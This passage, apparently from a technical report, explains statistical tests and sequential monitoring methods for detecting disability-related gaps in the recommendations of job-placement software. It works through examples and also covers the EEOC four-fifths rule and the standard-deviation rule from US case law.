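With three categories, the statistic must exceed 5.99 to be significant at the 5% level. The p-value here is about 0.09. About two-thirds of the statistic comes from the 12 candidates with sensory disabilities, whom the software recommended unusually often, so even a significant result would not have been evidence of harm to candidates with psychiatric disabilities.

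An industrial example in NIST's *Do all the processes have the same proportion of defectives?* shows the same limitation. Inspectors test 300 diodes from each of five production lots and find between 36 and 63 faulty ones per lot. The chi-square statistic is 12.1, above the limit of 9.5 for five groups, so the lots probably differ. One lot accounts for about 70% of the statistic, but the overall test shows only that the lots are not all alike.

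When comparing two groups, some software applies Yates's continuity correction, which slightly reduces the chi-square statistic. In simulations with 500 people per group, *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* found that the correction lowered the false-alarm rate from 5.4% to 4.7% and the detection rate from 81% to 79%. The correction matters little at that size, but it can change whether a result is statistically significant when a group is small.

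### Combining regions

The Mantel-Haenszel test compares people only within their own stratum and then adds up the evidence. For each region, the monitor calculates how many recommendations psychiatric candidates would receive if disability made no difference there:

| Region | Expected | Actual | Shortfall | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 × 161/290 = 49.97 | 41 | 8.97 | 15.38 |
| B | 10 × 32/110 = 2.91 | 2 | 0.91 | 1.89 |
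| Total | 52.87 | 43 | 9.87 | 17.27 |

The expected total is lower than the 57 calculated earlier because it uses the overall rate in each region, not the rate for physical candidates. The variance measures how much the count would fluctuate by chance. In each region it equals n₁n₀m₁m₀ / [N²(N − 1)], where n₁ and n₀ are the sizes of the two groups, m₁ and m₀ are the numbers recommended and not recommended, and N is the total. The test statistic is the squared total shortfall divided by the total variance:

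χ² = 9.87² / 17.27 = 5.6

The p-value is about 0.02, and a continuity correction would raise it only slightly. The pooled z-test gave an unremarkable result for the same 400 decisions, but comparing similar cases gives fairly good evidence of a gap. The method also estimates a common odds ratio of 0.56 (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.91), so the gap is probably real but could be anything from slight to severe.

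Combining strata can also reveal a pattern that few strata show clearly on their own. Penn State's *Safety and Efficacy (Phase II) Studies* gives a medical example in which patients on the treatment did better than those on placebo at all six clinics. Separate z-tests would be significant at only one clinic, but the Mantel-Haenszel test, which combines all six, gives a p-value of 0.0013. The test is probably the most useful of the standard tests for a placement service with many small offices, since it requires a large total sample but not a large sample from every office.

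Its main weakness is that gaps in opposite directions cancel out. SAS's *The FREQ Procedure*, a statistical software manual, warns that the test has low power when some strata favour a group and others disadvantage it. Mitratech, a compliance vendor, therefore advises employers to check that the pattern is consistent before combining results, and considers it inappropriate to combine events that favour a group with events that disfavour it. Taken literally, this advice is too strict for small strata. Two more recommendations in region B would have put psychiatric candidates ahead there, and a service with 20 small regions will nearly always have a few where the gap is reversed by chance.

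The Breslow-Day test checks more formally whether the odds ratio is the same in every region. It compares the actual counts in each region with the counts expected if the common odds ratio applied everywhere. The regional odds ratios here, 0.56 and 0.58, are almost identical, so the statistic is close to zero and the p-value is about 0.96.

That result is weaker than it looks because, as SAS notes, the Breslow-Day test needs a fairly large sample in every stratum and may have little power even then. If the software had recommended four of the ten candidates with psychiatric disabilities in region B, a higher rate than for candidates with physical disabilities, the p-value would still have been about 0.15. Zelen's exact test, a counterpart to Fisher's, avoids the large-sample approximation when strata are small, but it does not make up for the lack of data.

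### Regression with several factors

Logistic regression can adjust for education, distance and work experience as well as region. It models the logarithm of the odds of a recommendation. For the two-region example the model is:

log odds = b₀ + b₁ × psychiatric + b₂ × region B + b₃ × (psychiatric and in region B)

Each variable is 1 if the description applies and 0 if it does not. The coefficient b₁ is the gap in region A, here −0.58, which gives the odds ratio of 0.56. The last term, an interaction, lets the gap differ between regions. Its estimate is 0.04, with a standard error of 0.86, so the odds ratio in region B could be from a fifth of the ratio in region A to more than five times as large.

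Interactions need a lot of data. If a service splits its candidates into two equal halves, it needs about four times as many people to detect a difference between the halves' gaps as to detect an overall gap of the same size. Ordinary logistic regression also fails if the software recommends nobody in a cell, because the logarithm of zero odds is undefined. A monitor should raise an alert in that case, so it needs an exact test or one of the pooling methods described below as a fallback.

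### Scores and rankings

Permutation tests work for metrics such as average score or ranking exposure, whose chance variation has no simple formula. Suppose a service wants to know whether candidates with psychiatric disabilities rank lower than candidates with physical disabilities in the lists it sends to employers. It first calculates the gap in average exposure between the two groups. It then shuffles the disability labels at random within each list, keeping the ranks fixed, and recalculates the gap, repeating the shuffle perhaps 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a gap at least as large as the real one.

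This simple version can mislead because it tests whether the two groups' data are identical in every respect, while the monitor usually wants to know only whether one metric is equal (DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2020, *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests*). Suppose 300 physical and 100 psychiatric candidates have the same average score, but the standard deviation is 5 points for the physical group and 15 for the psychiatric group. Shuffling evens out the groups' spread, so the shuffled gaps vary less than the gaps that chance produces between the actual groups. This raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 20%. If the larger group has the more variable scores, the test instead misses true differences.

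A hiring test that is accessible to some disabled candidates but not to others could easily produce such a difference in spread. DiCiccio and colleagues propose dividing the gap by a standard error that accounts for each group's own spread, both in the real data and after every shuffle. This corrects the false-alarm rate in large samples. They also found that some open-source fairness packages used permutation tests that were invalid for their stated purpose. Unequal spread can distort tests of the equal-opportunity rate but not of simple selection rates, because two groups with equal selection rates also have equal spread.

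All these tests must account for how the data arose. If one person applies 40 times, the 40 results are not independent, and a test that treats them as independent will greatly overstate the strength of the evidence. The monitor can count people instead of applications, or keep each person's applications together when shuffling the data.

| Test | Question | Suitable sample |
|---|---|---|
| Two-proportion z-test | Do two groups have different rates? | Expected counts of at least 5; 30 is safer |
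| Fisher's exact test | The same | Any size, but it misses most gaps in tiny groups |
| Chi-square test | Do the rates of several categories differ at all? | Expected counts of at least 5 in 80% of cells |
| Mantel-Haenszel test | Do two groups differ when compared within strata? | Large in total; strata can be small |
| Breslow-Day test | Is the gap the same in every stratum? | Large in every stratum |
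| Logistic regression | Does a gap remain after adjustment, and does it vary? | Hundreds of people; far more for interactions |
| Permutation test | Do scores, ranks or other metrics differ? | Moderate to large if the groups differ in spread |

### How many people a test needs

Power is the probability that a test detects a gap of a given size when the gap exists. Planners often aim for 80%, which still means missing one real gap in five. A table from a Cambridge brain-research unit, MRC CBU's *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test*, gives the numbers needed:

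| True selection rates | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 50% and 40% | 389 |
| 50% and 30% | 95 |
| 50% and 20% | 40 |
| 20% and 10% | 201 |

Selection rates of 50% and 40% give an impact ratio of 0.8, which is the four-fifths line. A test needs about 390 people per group to detect that disparity. It needs far more when selection is rare. Rates of 10% and 8% also give a ratio of 0.8, but detecting the difference takes about 3,200 people per group.

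A large reference group helps only up to a point. With three candidates with physical disabilities for every candidate with a psychiatric disability, a service needs about 260 people in the psychiatric group to detect a gap between 50% and 40%. Even with an unlimited number in the physical group, it would need about 195. The service in the example handles 100 candidates with psychiatric disabilities a quarter, so reaching 260 would take nearly eight months.

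With one quarter's data, the test has only about a 41% chance of detecting a true gap of 10 points. Low power also distorts the gaps that a monitor reports. In this batch, an observed gap must exceed about 11 points to be significant, so if the true gap is 10 points, any significant result against candidates with psychiatric disabilities would overstate it.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) describes a resolution limit for small groups, the point at which statistical uncertainty exceeds the gap being measured. A monitor should therefore report a small group without a significant gap as unresolved, not as fairly treated. The paper proposes a score called the significant excess, which is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the confidence interval. In region A, the gap is 14 points and the interval runs from 2 to 27, so the score is 2 points. In region B, the score is zero. The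 score is a reasonable way to rank well-supported gaps, but a manager who sees only the zero could easily mistake it for evidence of fair treatment.

Large samples cause the opposite problem. With 100,000 people per group, the difference between selection rates of 50% and 49.5% is statistically significant, although the impact ratio is 0.99. *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (2015) warns that a significant gap may be trivial, and that a nonsignificant gap may still be discrimination that the sample was too small to show. Reporting the gap with its confidence interval reduces the risk of either mistake.

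### Testing hundreds of cells

Suppose a national service monitors five disability categories, four education levels and 20 regions, which make 400 cells. If the software treats everyone equally and the service tests each cell at the 5% level, about 20 results should be significant by chance. With 1,000 job seekers, the average cell has 2.5 people. Exact tests would then produce fewer than 20 false alarms, but only because cells this small rarely give a significant result, even when the software discriminates.

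The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, here 0.05/400 = 0.000125. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) explains that this keeps the probability of at least one false alarm at or below 5%. The stricter level reduces statistical power, so a monitor would need about 1,100 people per group instead of 390 to detect a difference between 40% and 50%. The paper does not cover overlapping groups, which it says require more care. The 5% limit still holds for them, but someone with hearing loss and depression may contribute to alerts in two categories, which then look like separate findings.

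The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure tolerates some false alarms in exchange for more power. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of alerts that are false. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) applies it to subgroups in three steps: sort the p-values from smallest to largest, find the largest rank k for which the p-value is at most (k/m) × α, and flag every group up to that rank. Here m is the number of tests and α is the chosen rate. Suppose a service tests ten regions at α = 0.05, and the five smallest p-values are as follows, with the others all above 0.1:

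| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.014 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.025 |

Without correction, the service would flag five regions. Bonferroni flags one and Benjamini-Hochberg flags four. Benjamini-Hochberg includes the region at rank 2, even though its p-value is above its own limit, because the region at rank 4 meets its limit.

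The guarantee applies to the average share of false flags over many audits, not to the share in any one audit. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) tests the procedure on simulated audits of 1,000 cases in 26 groups. When none of the groups has a true violation, every flag is false, so the false discovery rate is the probability of flagging any group at all. The theorem in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* also assumes that no group's share of the population is close to zero, so it does not cover the rarest disabilities.

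The right correction for multiple tests depends on what happens after an alert. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, argue that a false alarm does less harm than wrongly certifying a system as fair. They therefore control only the false discovery rate (the expected share of flags that are false) when they flag groups, but require all their bounds to hold simultaneously when they certify them. In an audit of a score used to predict reoffending, they examined 58 groups defined by race, sex and age, and flagged those whose false-positive rate was more than 5 percentage points above average, with the false discovery rate set at 10%. A similar rate seems reasonable for disability alerts that only prompt staff to check a region's records. An alert that automatically suspends a placement system probably needs stronger evidence.

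A monitor can also run fewer tests. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* argues that an audit of a hiring vendor should analyse each position separately, and it reports results with and without the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. But most positions would have too few applicants with a disclosed disability for a separate test. A single Mantel-Haenszel comparison across positions for each disability category, chosen in advance, would have much more power. If the combined test finds a gap, the monitor can then examine the positions separately to locate it.

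### Borrowing strength between small cells

Even a large dataset can have very few people in some subgroups. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, drew a sample of 5,000 hospital patients. It included 620 women over 80, but only six of them were Hispanic. Eight of the 32 groups defined by sex, age and ethnicity had fewer than ten people. They note that analysts tend to leave such groups out or merge them into an "other" category. Rare disabilities are often treated the same way.

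Partial pooling is a compromise between analysing each cell alone and merging them all. In its simplest form, each cell's estimate moves towards the overall rate, and it moves further when the cell has less data:

estimate = overall rate + w × (cell's rate − overall rate), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here τ² measures how much true rates vary between cells, and σ² is the chance variation in the cell's observed rate. Suppose the overall rate is 48% and true rates typically differ from it by 5 points. If the software recommended 2 of 10 people in a cell, w is about 0.09 and the estimate is 45%. If it recommended 40 of 200, the observed rate is still 20%, but w is 0.67 and the estimate is 29%.

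A multilevel model extends this to several factors. It estimates general effects for disability category, education and region, then adds an adjustment for each cell that stays near zero unless the data support a larger one. The estimate for candidates with psychiatric disabilities and no diploma in region B therefore also uses data from other candidates with psychiatric disabilities, other candidates without diplomas and other candidates in region B.

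Herlihy and colleagues used a related regression method on the hospital data. It gave much more accurate estimates than analysing each group separately, especially in groups of 25 or fewer, and its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and just as reliable. A competing model produced even narrower intervals, but they missed the true value too often. The researchers could also test whether people who belong to two disadvantaged groups fare worse than the separate disadvantages would predict, by checking whether interaction terms improve the model. These results concern race, age and sex, but they should carry over to disability if related cells resemble each other. That is less certain for a category as mixed as "sensory".

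Employers that use the same vendor's software could also share information. *SureMap* (2024) shows that this can improve estimates when several clients evaluate the same model, each on its own data. An employer with four blind applicants a year has little chance of detecting a gap alone, but 200 such employers together might detect one if they record disability in the same way.

The main objection to partial pooling is that it can hide the worst case. If a small office really does reject nearly all candidates with psychiatric disabilities, the model will attribute most of the difference to chance and estimate a rate close to the average. The method reduces error overall but can increase it for an unusual cell. A service that uses it should also show the raw counts and have someone read the files in cells where the software recommended nobody.

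### Testing before anyone is affected

A service can collect data before any harm occurs by running the new software on old applications and testing the recommendations it would have made. Cherian and Candès's method requires only the model's outputs on cases that were not used to train it, so an auditor can apply it without access to the model's internals. In *Game based assessments of cognitive ability in recruitment*, researchers built a scoring method on one set of job applicants and then checked it on 3,107 others, using both the four-fifths rule and significance tests. The US guidelines they followed cover race, sex and ethnicity, but a vendor could run the same check for disability if enough applicants had disclosed one.

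Replay is quick, and several years of records may supply the 260 candidates with psychiatric disabilities that a single quarter cannot. However, the records omit applicants who gave up on an inaccessible form and those whom an earlier filter excluded. They also cannot show whether a new video interview works with a screen reader. The service has no job outcomes for rejected candidates, so it still cannot reliably compare equal-opportunity rates.

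Another option is to run the software silently beside current practice. It scores new candidates as they arrive, but staff do not see the scores and they decide as before. The service can then test the software on current vacancies and candidates, and compare its gaps with those of the staff it might replace. The run has to last until the sample is large enough, which takes nearly eight months in the example. It cannot show how staff and employers will respond to the recommendations, such as whether caseworkers will overrule the software more often for some disability categories than for others. If candidates have to take an extra test to generate the scores, they get no benefit from it.

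A service that already uses the software can test each batch of recommendations before sending it to employers, and have staff review the batch if the test finds a gap. But a week's batch in the example would contain only about 23 candidates with physical disabilities and eight with psychiatric disabilities. If the software recommended 12 of the 23, Fisher's test would be significant only if the software recommended none of the eight. Holding recommendations for a whole quarter would make a gap easier to detect, but many of the vacancies would be gone by the time employers received the candidates' names.

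If the service releases every batch that shows no significant gap, small batches will nearly always pass, and candidates bear the risk that the test missed a real gap. A stricter rule would release a batch only if the confidence interval excludes gaps larger than some tolerance, such as 10 points. The quarterly batch would fail this rule because its interval extends to 18 points. But at selection rates near 50%, even software that selects both groups at the same rate would need about 390 people per group to have an 80% chance of passing. For rare disabilities, the stricter rule would therefore block almost every batch.

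A workable compromise may be to require this standard only for the larger categories, before launch, using replayed cases. For smaller categories, the service could rely on matched applications, accessibility tests with disabled users, and staff review of individual rejections. None of these would reliably estimate the gap among real candidates, but each could find a barrier that affects only a few people.

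## Alert thresholds and repeated checks over time

A monitor that checks a placement system every month needs a threshold for telling ordinary fluctuations from results that warrant an alert. The two usual thresholds are an impact ratio of 0.8 and a gap of two or three standard deviations. US officials and judges set both in the 1970s for disputes about race, ethnicity and sex, and neither is adjusted for repeated monthly checks.

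### Where the two lines come from

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC (1978), the US agency that enforces the laws against job discrimination, adopted jointly with other federal agencies. The agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller gap can also count if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer has discouraged a group from applying. A larger gap may not count if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant, in which case the agencies may look at a longer period or at the same procedure in use elsewhere.

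In one example from the EEOC's *Questions & Answers* on the Guidelines, an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants, a hiring-rate ratio of 0.75. The agencies would not assume adverse impact, because hiring one more Black applicant in place of a white one would make the Black hiring rate higher than the white rate. They would assume it if the lower rate continued long enough to form a pattern. In another example, an employer rejects anyone with an arrest record, which excludes 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of other white people. The ratio of the pass rates is 0.94, but the agencies would still find adverse impact, because the sample is large and Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified.

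The agencies preferred a rule of thumb to a significance test because a test on a small sample will often fail to confirm even a large real difference. They described the rule as a practical way to focus on serious discrepancies, not as a legal definition. The EEOC's *Select Issues*, 2023 guidance on hiring software, repeats that the rule is "merely a rule of thumb" and warns that the agency might not accept compliance with it as sufficient.

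None of these documents sets a threshold for disability. The Guidelines exclude duties under the Rehabilitation Act, which bars disability discrimination by federal agencies and contractors, and the 2023 guidance covers only race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. An employer that applies the 0.8 line to disabled applicants is using it by analogy. The line may also lose some of its official backing. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC planned to rescind its part of the Guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026.

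The standard-deviation rule began in a footnote to *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a U.S. Supreme Court case about grand jury selection in a Texas county where 79.1% of residents were Mexican-American. Over 11 years, officials had summoned 870 people as possible grand jurors, of whom 339 were Mexican-American. A random draw would have produced about 688. The standard deviation, which measures how much such a count typically varies by chance, is √(870 × 0.791 × 0.209), or about 12, so the shortfall was about 29 standard deviations. The Court wrote that in samples this large, a difference of more than "two or three standard deviations" would make a social scientist doubt that the draw was random.

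Three months later, the U.S. Supreme Court applied the rule to employment in *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), a case about a district near St. Louis that had hired 15 Black teachers out of 405 in two years. If the labour market included the city, 15.4% of available teachers were Black, and the shortfall in Black hires was more than six standard deviations. If it excluded the city, 5.7% were Black, and the shortfall was less than two. The Court sent the case back to determine which comparison was right, and added that it did not mean to require precise calculations of statistical significance.

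The phrase "two or three" also allows thresholds with very different false-alarm rates. Chance alone produces a gap of more than two standard deviations in about one in 22 tests, and more than three in about one in 370.

### How often each line gives a false alarm

Suppose software has a 50% chance of recommending any candidate, regardless of disability category, and one category has 20 candidates a month. The reference group is so large that its rate stays at 50%. The small category falls below the four-fifths line whenever the software recommends seven or fewer of the 20, which happens by chance in about 13% of months. Over twelve independent monthly checks, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.868¹², or about 82%.

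| Candidates per month | False alarm in one check | At least one in twelve checks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17% | 90% |
| 20 | 13% | 82% |
| 50 | 6% | 52% |
| 100 | 1.8% | 19% |
| 200 | 0.2% | 2% |

False alarms are more common when selection is rare. If the software recommends 10% of everyone, a category of 20 people falls below the alert threshold when it gets one recommendation or none, which happens by chance in 39% of months.

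The Guidelines also compare each group with whichever group has the highest rate, which adds false alarms when the groups are small. With four groups of 20 candidates each, all with a true rate of 50%, at least one group's observed rate falls below four-fifths of the highest in about 86% of months. Using a large, fixed reference group avoids most of these added false alarms.

The four-fifths rule is better than a standard-deviation threshold at catching large gaps in small groups, as the agencies intended. If the true rate for the category of 20 drops to 35%, the four-fifths rule flags it in 60% of months. A threshold of two standard deviations, which requires five or fewer recommendations, flags it in 25% of months, and a threshold of three standard deviations flags it in 4%.

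In large groups, the standard-deviation rule is stricter than the four-fifths rule. With 10,000 people per group and selection rates of 50% and 48%, the gap is 2.8 standard deviations, although the impact ratio is 0.96. Selection rates of 50% and 40% put a group exactly on the four-fifths line. With about 200 people per group, those rates also differ by two standard deviations, so the four-fifths rule is stricter only in groups smaller than that.

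### Why repeated checks inflate false alarms

If a monitor tests each month's data separately at the 5% level, it has a 46% chance of raising at least one false alarm in twelve months. Testing all the data collected so far each month, which statisticians call peeking, lowers this risk because successive totals overlap. But the chance of a false alarm is still about 14% after five tests, 19% after ten and 25% after twenty, and it approaches 100% as testing continues. This happens because the gap in the cumulative data drifts up and down by chance, and the monitor raises an alert the first time the gap crosses the threshold, even if it would have fallen back a month later.

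Cano and colleagues define two kinds of guarantee for a monitor that reports a range for the true rate. A pointwise guarantee means the range has, say, a 95% probability of containing the true rate at any one moment. A monitor with only this guarantee will almost surely be wrong at some point if it runs long enough. A uniform guarantee means there is a 95% probability that the range contains the true rate at every moment.

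A guarantee that holds over unlimited checks requires wider ranges than one that holds for a single check. For one group with a constant selection rate, the margin after 100 cases is 14 percentage points either way for a single check and 28 points for unlimited checks. After 1,000 cases, the margins are about 4 and 9 points. Because margins shrink with the square root of the sample size, doubling the margin means a monitor needs roughly four times as many cases to regain the same precision, which could take years for a rare disability.

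If a service plans exactly twelve checks, it can use the Bonferroni correction and require a p-value below 0.0042 each time. If monitoring has no end date, the service can halve the significance level at each check, but by the twelfth check it needs a p-value of about 0.00001, which few real gaps would produce.

### Control charts and cumulative sums

Manufacturers have dealt with repeated checks since the 1920s by estimating how long a monitor runs, on average, before a false alarm and how long it takes to detect a real change. A control chart plots each month's result and raises an alarm when a point is more than three standard deviations from the expected value. For the category of 20, three or fewer recommendations would raise an alarm.

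A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, carries small shortfalls forward from month to month. If X is the number of candidates recommended this month, one version for this category is:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + 8 − X)

The 8 is the four-fifths line for 20 candidates. A month with fewer than 8 recommendations adds the shortfall to the total, and a month with more subtracts the excess. The total never goes below zero, so a good year cannot offset a later bad one. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm at 7, and the software recommends 6, 7, 9, 5 and 6 candidates in five successive months. The total goes 2, 3, 2, 5, 7, so the alarm comes in the fifth month, although none of the five months would have triggered the control chart.

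The next table compares average waiting times if the true rate stays at 50%, and if it has dropped to 35%.

| Rule | Average wait for a false alarm | Average wait to detect the drop |
|---|---|---|
| Four-fifths rule, checked monthly | 8 months | 2 months |
| Control chart, three standard deviations | 65 years | 23 months |
| CUSUM, alarm at 7 | 85 years | 7 months |
| CUSUM, alarm at 4 | 7 years | 4 months |

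With the alarm set at 7, the CUSUM runs longer on average before a false alarm than the control chart does, and it takes less than a third as long to detect the drop. The category still loses three recommendations a month until the total reaches 7, or about 20 in all.

Even with a wait of 65 or 85 years between false alarms in each cell, a national service with 400 cells of this size would get one every two or three months. With the four-fifths rule, it would get about 53 a month. The designer also has to choose what size of drop to look for. The version here suits a fall to about 35% and would be slow to react to a fall to 45%, because the software would still recommend more than eight candidates in a typical month.

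A CUSUM limits how often false alarms occur, but one will eventually happen. That may be acceptable when an alarm leads to a file review. A regulator that intends to accuse a company of discrimination would probably want to cap the probability of ever raising a false alarm.

### Testing by betting

*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) describes a sequential test with such a cap. An imaginary sceptic starts with a wealth of 1 and bets, case after case, that the software treats two groups differently. If the software is fair, the bets are fair too and she can grow rich only by luck, so great wealth is evidence that the software is unfair.

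For each pair of candidates, one from each group, write Y₀ for the decision on the reference candidate and Y₁ for the decision on the other, with 1 for a recommendation and 0 for none. The wealth changes as follows:

new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ × (Y₀ − Y₁)]

The stake λ is the share of her wealth that she risks, and she must choose it before she sees the pair. If λ is 0.2, her wealth grows by 20% when the software recommends only the reference candidate, shrinks by 20% when it recommends only the other candidate, and stays the same when it treats both alike. A negative stake is a bet that the software favours the other group.

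The test raises an alert when wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the highest acceptable probability of ever giving a false alarm. If α is 5%, the threshold is 20. When selection rates are equal, every bet has an average profit of zero, so the sceptic's average wealth stays at 1 whatever stakes she chooses and whenever she decides to stop. If she had more than a 5% chance of reaching 20, she could stop as soon as she got there and her average wealth would exceed 1, which is impossible when the bets are fair. This result, called Ville's inequality, applies to the whole monitoring period, so the monitor can check after every case, stop early or continue past its planned end without pushing the probability of a false alarm above α.

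How quickly wealth grows depends on the stake. If the true rates are 50% and 40%, the best fixed stake is 0.2, and wealth reaches 20 after roughly 300 pairs. An ordinary test run once on a finished batch needs about 390 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the same gap. In practice, the best stake is unknown in advance, so Chugg and colleagues use an algorithm that adjusts the stake as results come in, which delays the alert somewhat. Their bound on the average time to an alert grows as (1/Δ²) × log(1/(Δ²α)), where Δ is the gap, so halving a 10-point gap makes the bound almost five times as large.

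The method has several extensions that matter for disability:

- **Rare groups.** The monitor waits until it has a new case from each group and bets with the average of any that have accumulated in the larger one. The speed therefore depends on the smaller group.
- **Several categories.** With four categories, the monitor plays three games, each between neighbours in a list, and raises an alert when wealth in any of them reaches 60.
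- **Tolerance.** The monitor can test whether the gap exceeds some small value, such as 5 points. Detecting a true gap of 10 points then takes about as long as detecting a 5-point gap without the tolerance.
- **Uneven sampling.** A service that checks more files in one region than in another can reweight them, at the price of a slower test.

Chugg and colleagues compared the betting method with repeated permutation tests on data about credit default, health insurance and the US census. They used two versions of the permutation tests. One tested after every batch without correction, and the other halved the allowed error at each batch. Without correction, the false-alarm rate was far above the intended level, and it was above 50% in the few cases where this version detected unfairness faster than betting. The corrected version was usually too cautious and therefore slow. The betting method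 kept false alarms within the intended level and was almost always the fastest at any given false-alarm rate.

Another experiment used a fair model for 400 steps and then switched to an unfair one. Every method took longer to detect the unfairness. The betting method stayed within its guaranteed limit, but the corrected permutation tests sometimes exceeded theirs because the data before and after the switch were no longer interchangeable.

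These results make a good case against repeating an ordinary test, but they are weaker evidence about placement systems. None of the data came from hiring, and the experiments used violations of equal opportunity, which requires knowing the right answer for everyone. Chugg and colleagues also left out other sequential methods, so the experiments do not show whether a service would do better with betting or a CUSUM. A CUSUM may react faster to a sudden change after a long fair period, because the sceptic's wealth can shrink during that period and must recover before the betting test raises an alert.

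### What monitors have to assume

No monitor can handle every possible pattern of change. Cano and colleagues show this with the example of a coin that lands tails until some unknown toss and heads on every toss after that. However many tails a monitor records, it cannot determine whether the coin will switch to heads, so it cannot estimate the long-run average. Any claim about the software's underlying behaviour therefore needs an assumption about how that behaviour changes.

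A monitor that makes the simplest assumption, a constant selection rate, can report a bias that disappears over a longer period. In one example, a system alternates between a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time, and it rarely switches. Heads and tails are equally common over the long run, but a monitor that assumes a single coin would report a bias with high confidence. A placement service might likewise do well for candidates with psychiatric disabilities during the months when a few large employers are recruiting, and badly for the rest of the year. A monitor that started in the bad months would raise an alert that the yearly figures would not support. Candidates rejected in those months could still reasonably object to relying on the yearly figures, because better results in other months do not help them.

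Later monitors that Cano and colleagues survey relax the assumption of a constant rate but require other information about the system. One works only if the system's current state can be observed. Another doesn't require this, but does require a limit on how long the system takes to settle into its long-run pattern. A third requires the exact way each decision changes the odds of the next. A service that buys its software from a vendor is unlikely to know any of these things.

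The betting method needs fewer assumptions because it tests whether the two groups' rates are equal at every moment, while allowing both rates to change together. But its guarantee of detecting a gap is also more limited. If the rates differ for only a few months, the test may never raise an alert. Repeat applicants also cause a problem. A person whom the software has rejected ten times is likely to be rejected again, so her next result is not a fair bet even if the groups have equal rates overall. Counting each person once avoids this but leaves fewer cases.

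### Gaps that a threshold misses

A gap just within an alert threshold can persist indefinitely. If an employer selects 50% of non-disabled applicants and 42.5% of disabled applicants, the ratio is 0.85. With large groups, the four-fifths rule will almost never raise an alert, even though the employer selects 75 fewer of every thousand disabled applicants than it would at equal rates. Sequential tests will eventually detect such a gap, but they can need several hundred cases in each group.

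Some of the Guidelines' conventions would work poorly for disability. According to the EEOC, employers need not assess adverse impact for groups that make up less than 2% of the labour force or of the applicants, though they must keep records on them. Many individual impairments would probably fall below that share. Someone who voluntarily withdraws no longer counts as an applicant, so a blind person who abandons an inaccessible test might drop out of the calculation. The agencies add that an employer may have to justify standards that discourage one group disproportionately. If the whole selection process shows no adverse impact, the agencies usually do not examine its separate stages, so an inaccessible video interview could go unnoticed if other stages offset its effect.

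A monitor that reports a running average since launch is slow to show drift. If the software treats the category of 20 fairly for a year and the category's rate then drops from 50% to 35%, the running average takes two more years to fall to 40%. An average over only the last few months reacts faster but is noisier because it includes fewer cases.

Delayed outcomes further delay alerts. If success means staying in a job for six months, a monitor that needs seven months of results to detect a gap will raise an alert at least 13 months after the problem begins, and the service may have replaced the software by then.

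A published threshold also gives employers and vendors a target, and the simplest way to meet it is to choose which month to report. If the true selection rates are 50% for the comparison group and 35% for a disability category with 20 people a month, the category still passes the four-fifths rule in 40% of months, so an employer can almost always find a passing month in any year. A placement service could also raise its figures by recommending more disabled candidates for vacancies they have little chance of getting, since a recommendation takes almost no effort.

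Software can do this kind of tuning automatically. Cano and colleagues describe enforcers, programs that overturn individual decisions to keep a fairness measure within a target range. One design starts overturning decisions only when the probability of ending the period within that range falls too low. Used well, an enforcer could protect candidates while staff look for the cause of a gap. But it could also hold an impact ratio at 0.81 for years without anyone fixing the inaccessible test that caused the gap. Whether a candidate benefited would also depend on how late in the period she applied.

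Finally, staff may be free to ignore an alert. Under the Guidelines, an employer whose procedure has an adverse impact must produce evidence that the procedure is valid for the job or otherwise justify it. If the employer has kept no records and a group is underrepresented in its workforce, the agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing data. An alert on an internal dashboard usually has no such consequences. Staff who receive dozens of false alarms a month and don't have to respond to any will soon stop reading them.

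### The case for a crude public line

The best argument for the four-fifths rule is that almost anyone can check it. A rejected applicant, a union or a journalist who obtains the four counts can work out the ratio without relying on the employer's statistician. A betting test is also reproducible if the service publishes its staking rule in advance and then its record of decisions, but few applicants could follow the calculation, and publishing individual decisions about people with rare disabilities could identify them.

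More sophisticated tests also involve more choices. An employer can dispute the test itself, the correction for repeated looks, the strata and the tolerance, and any of these choices can keep a gap from triggering an alert. Chugg and colleagues include an optional final step that uses a random draw to decide whether to raise an alert when the data run out. With wealth at 8 and a target of 20, the probability of an alert would be 40%. The step is mathematically sound, but an agency would struggle to explain to a company or a rejected candidate that the result depended on a random number.

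The four-fifths rule is defensible as a trigger for closer review. It is not defensible when a vendor presents a ratio above 0.8 as proof of fairness, which was never the rule's purpose. In small groups the ratio mostly reflects chance, and in large groups a ratio above 0.8 can still leave a gap that affects hundreds of people. A service could reasonably publish the ratio and the counts for outsiders, and use a sequential test to decide how strongly to respond.

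### A graded alert

Large gaps with little evidence and small gaps with strong evidence call for different responses, which a single threshold cannot provide. Betting lends itself to several levels, because the probability that fair software ever pushes wealth to some value is at most one divided by that value. One possible design for a single disability category is:

| Trigger | Chance of a false alarm | Response |
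|---|---|---|
| Ratio below 0.8 in any month, or nobody recommended | High in small groups | A caseworker reads the rejected files within a week |
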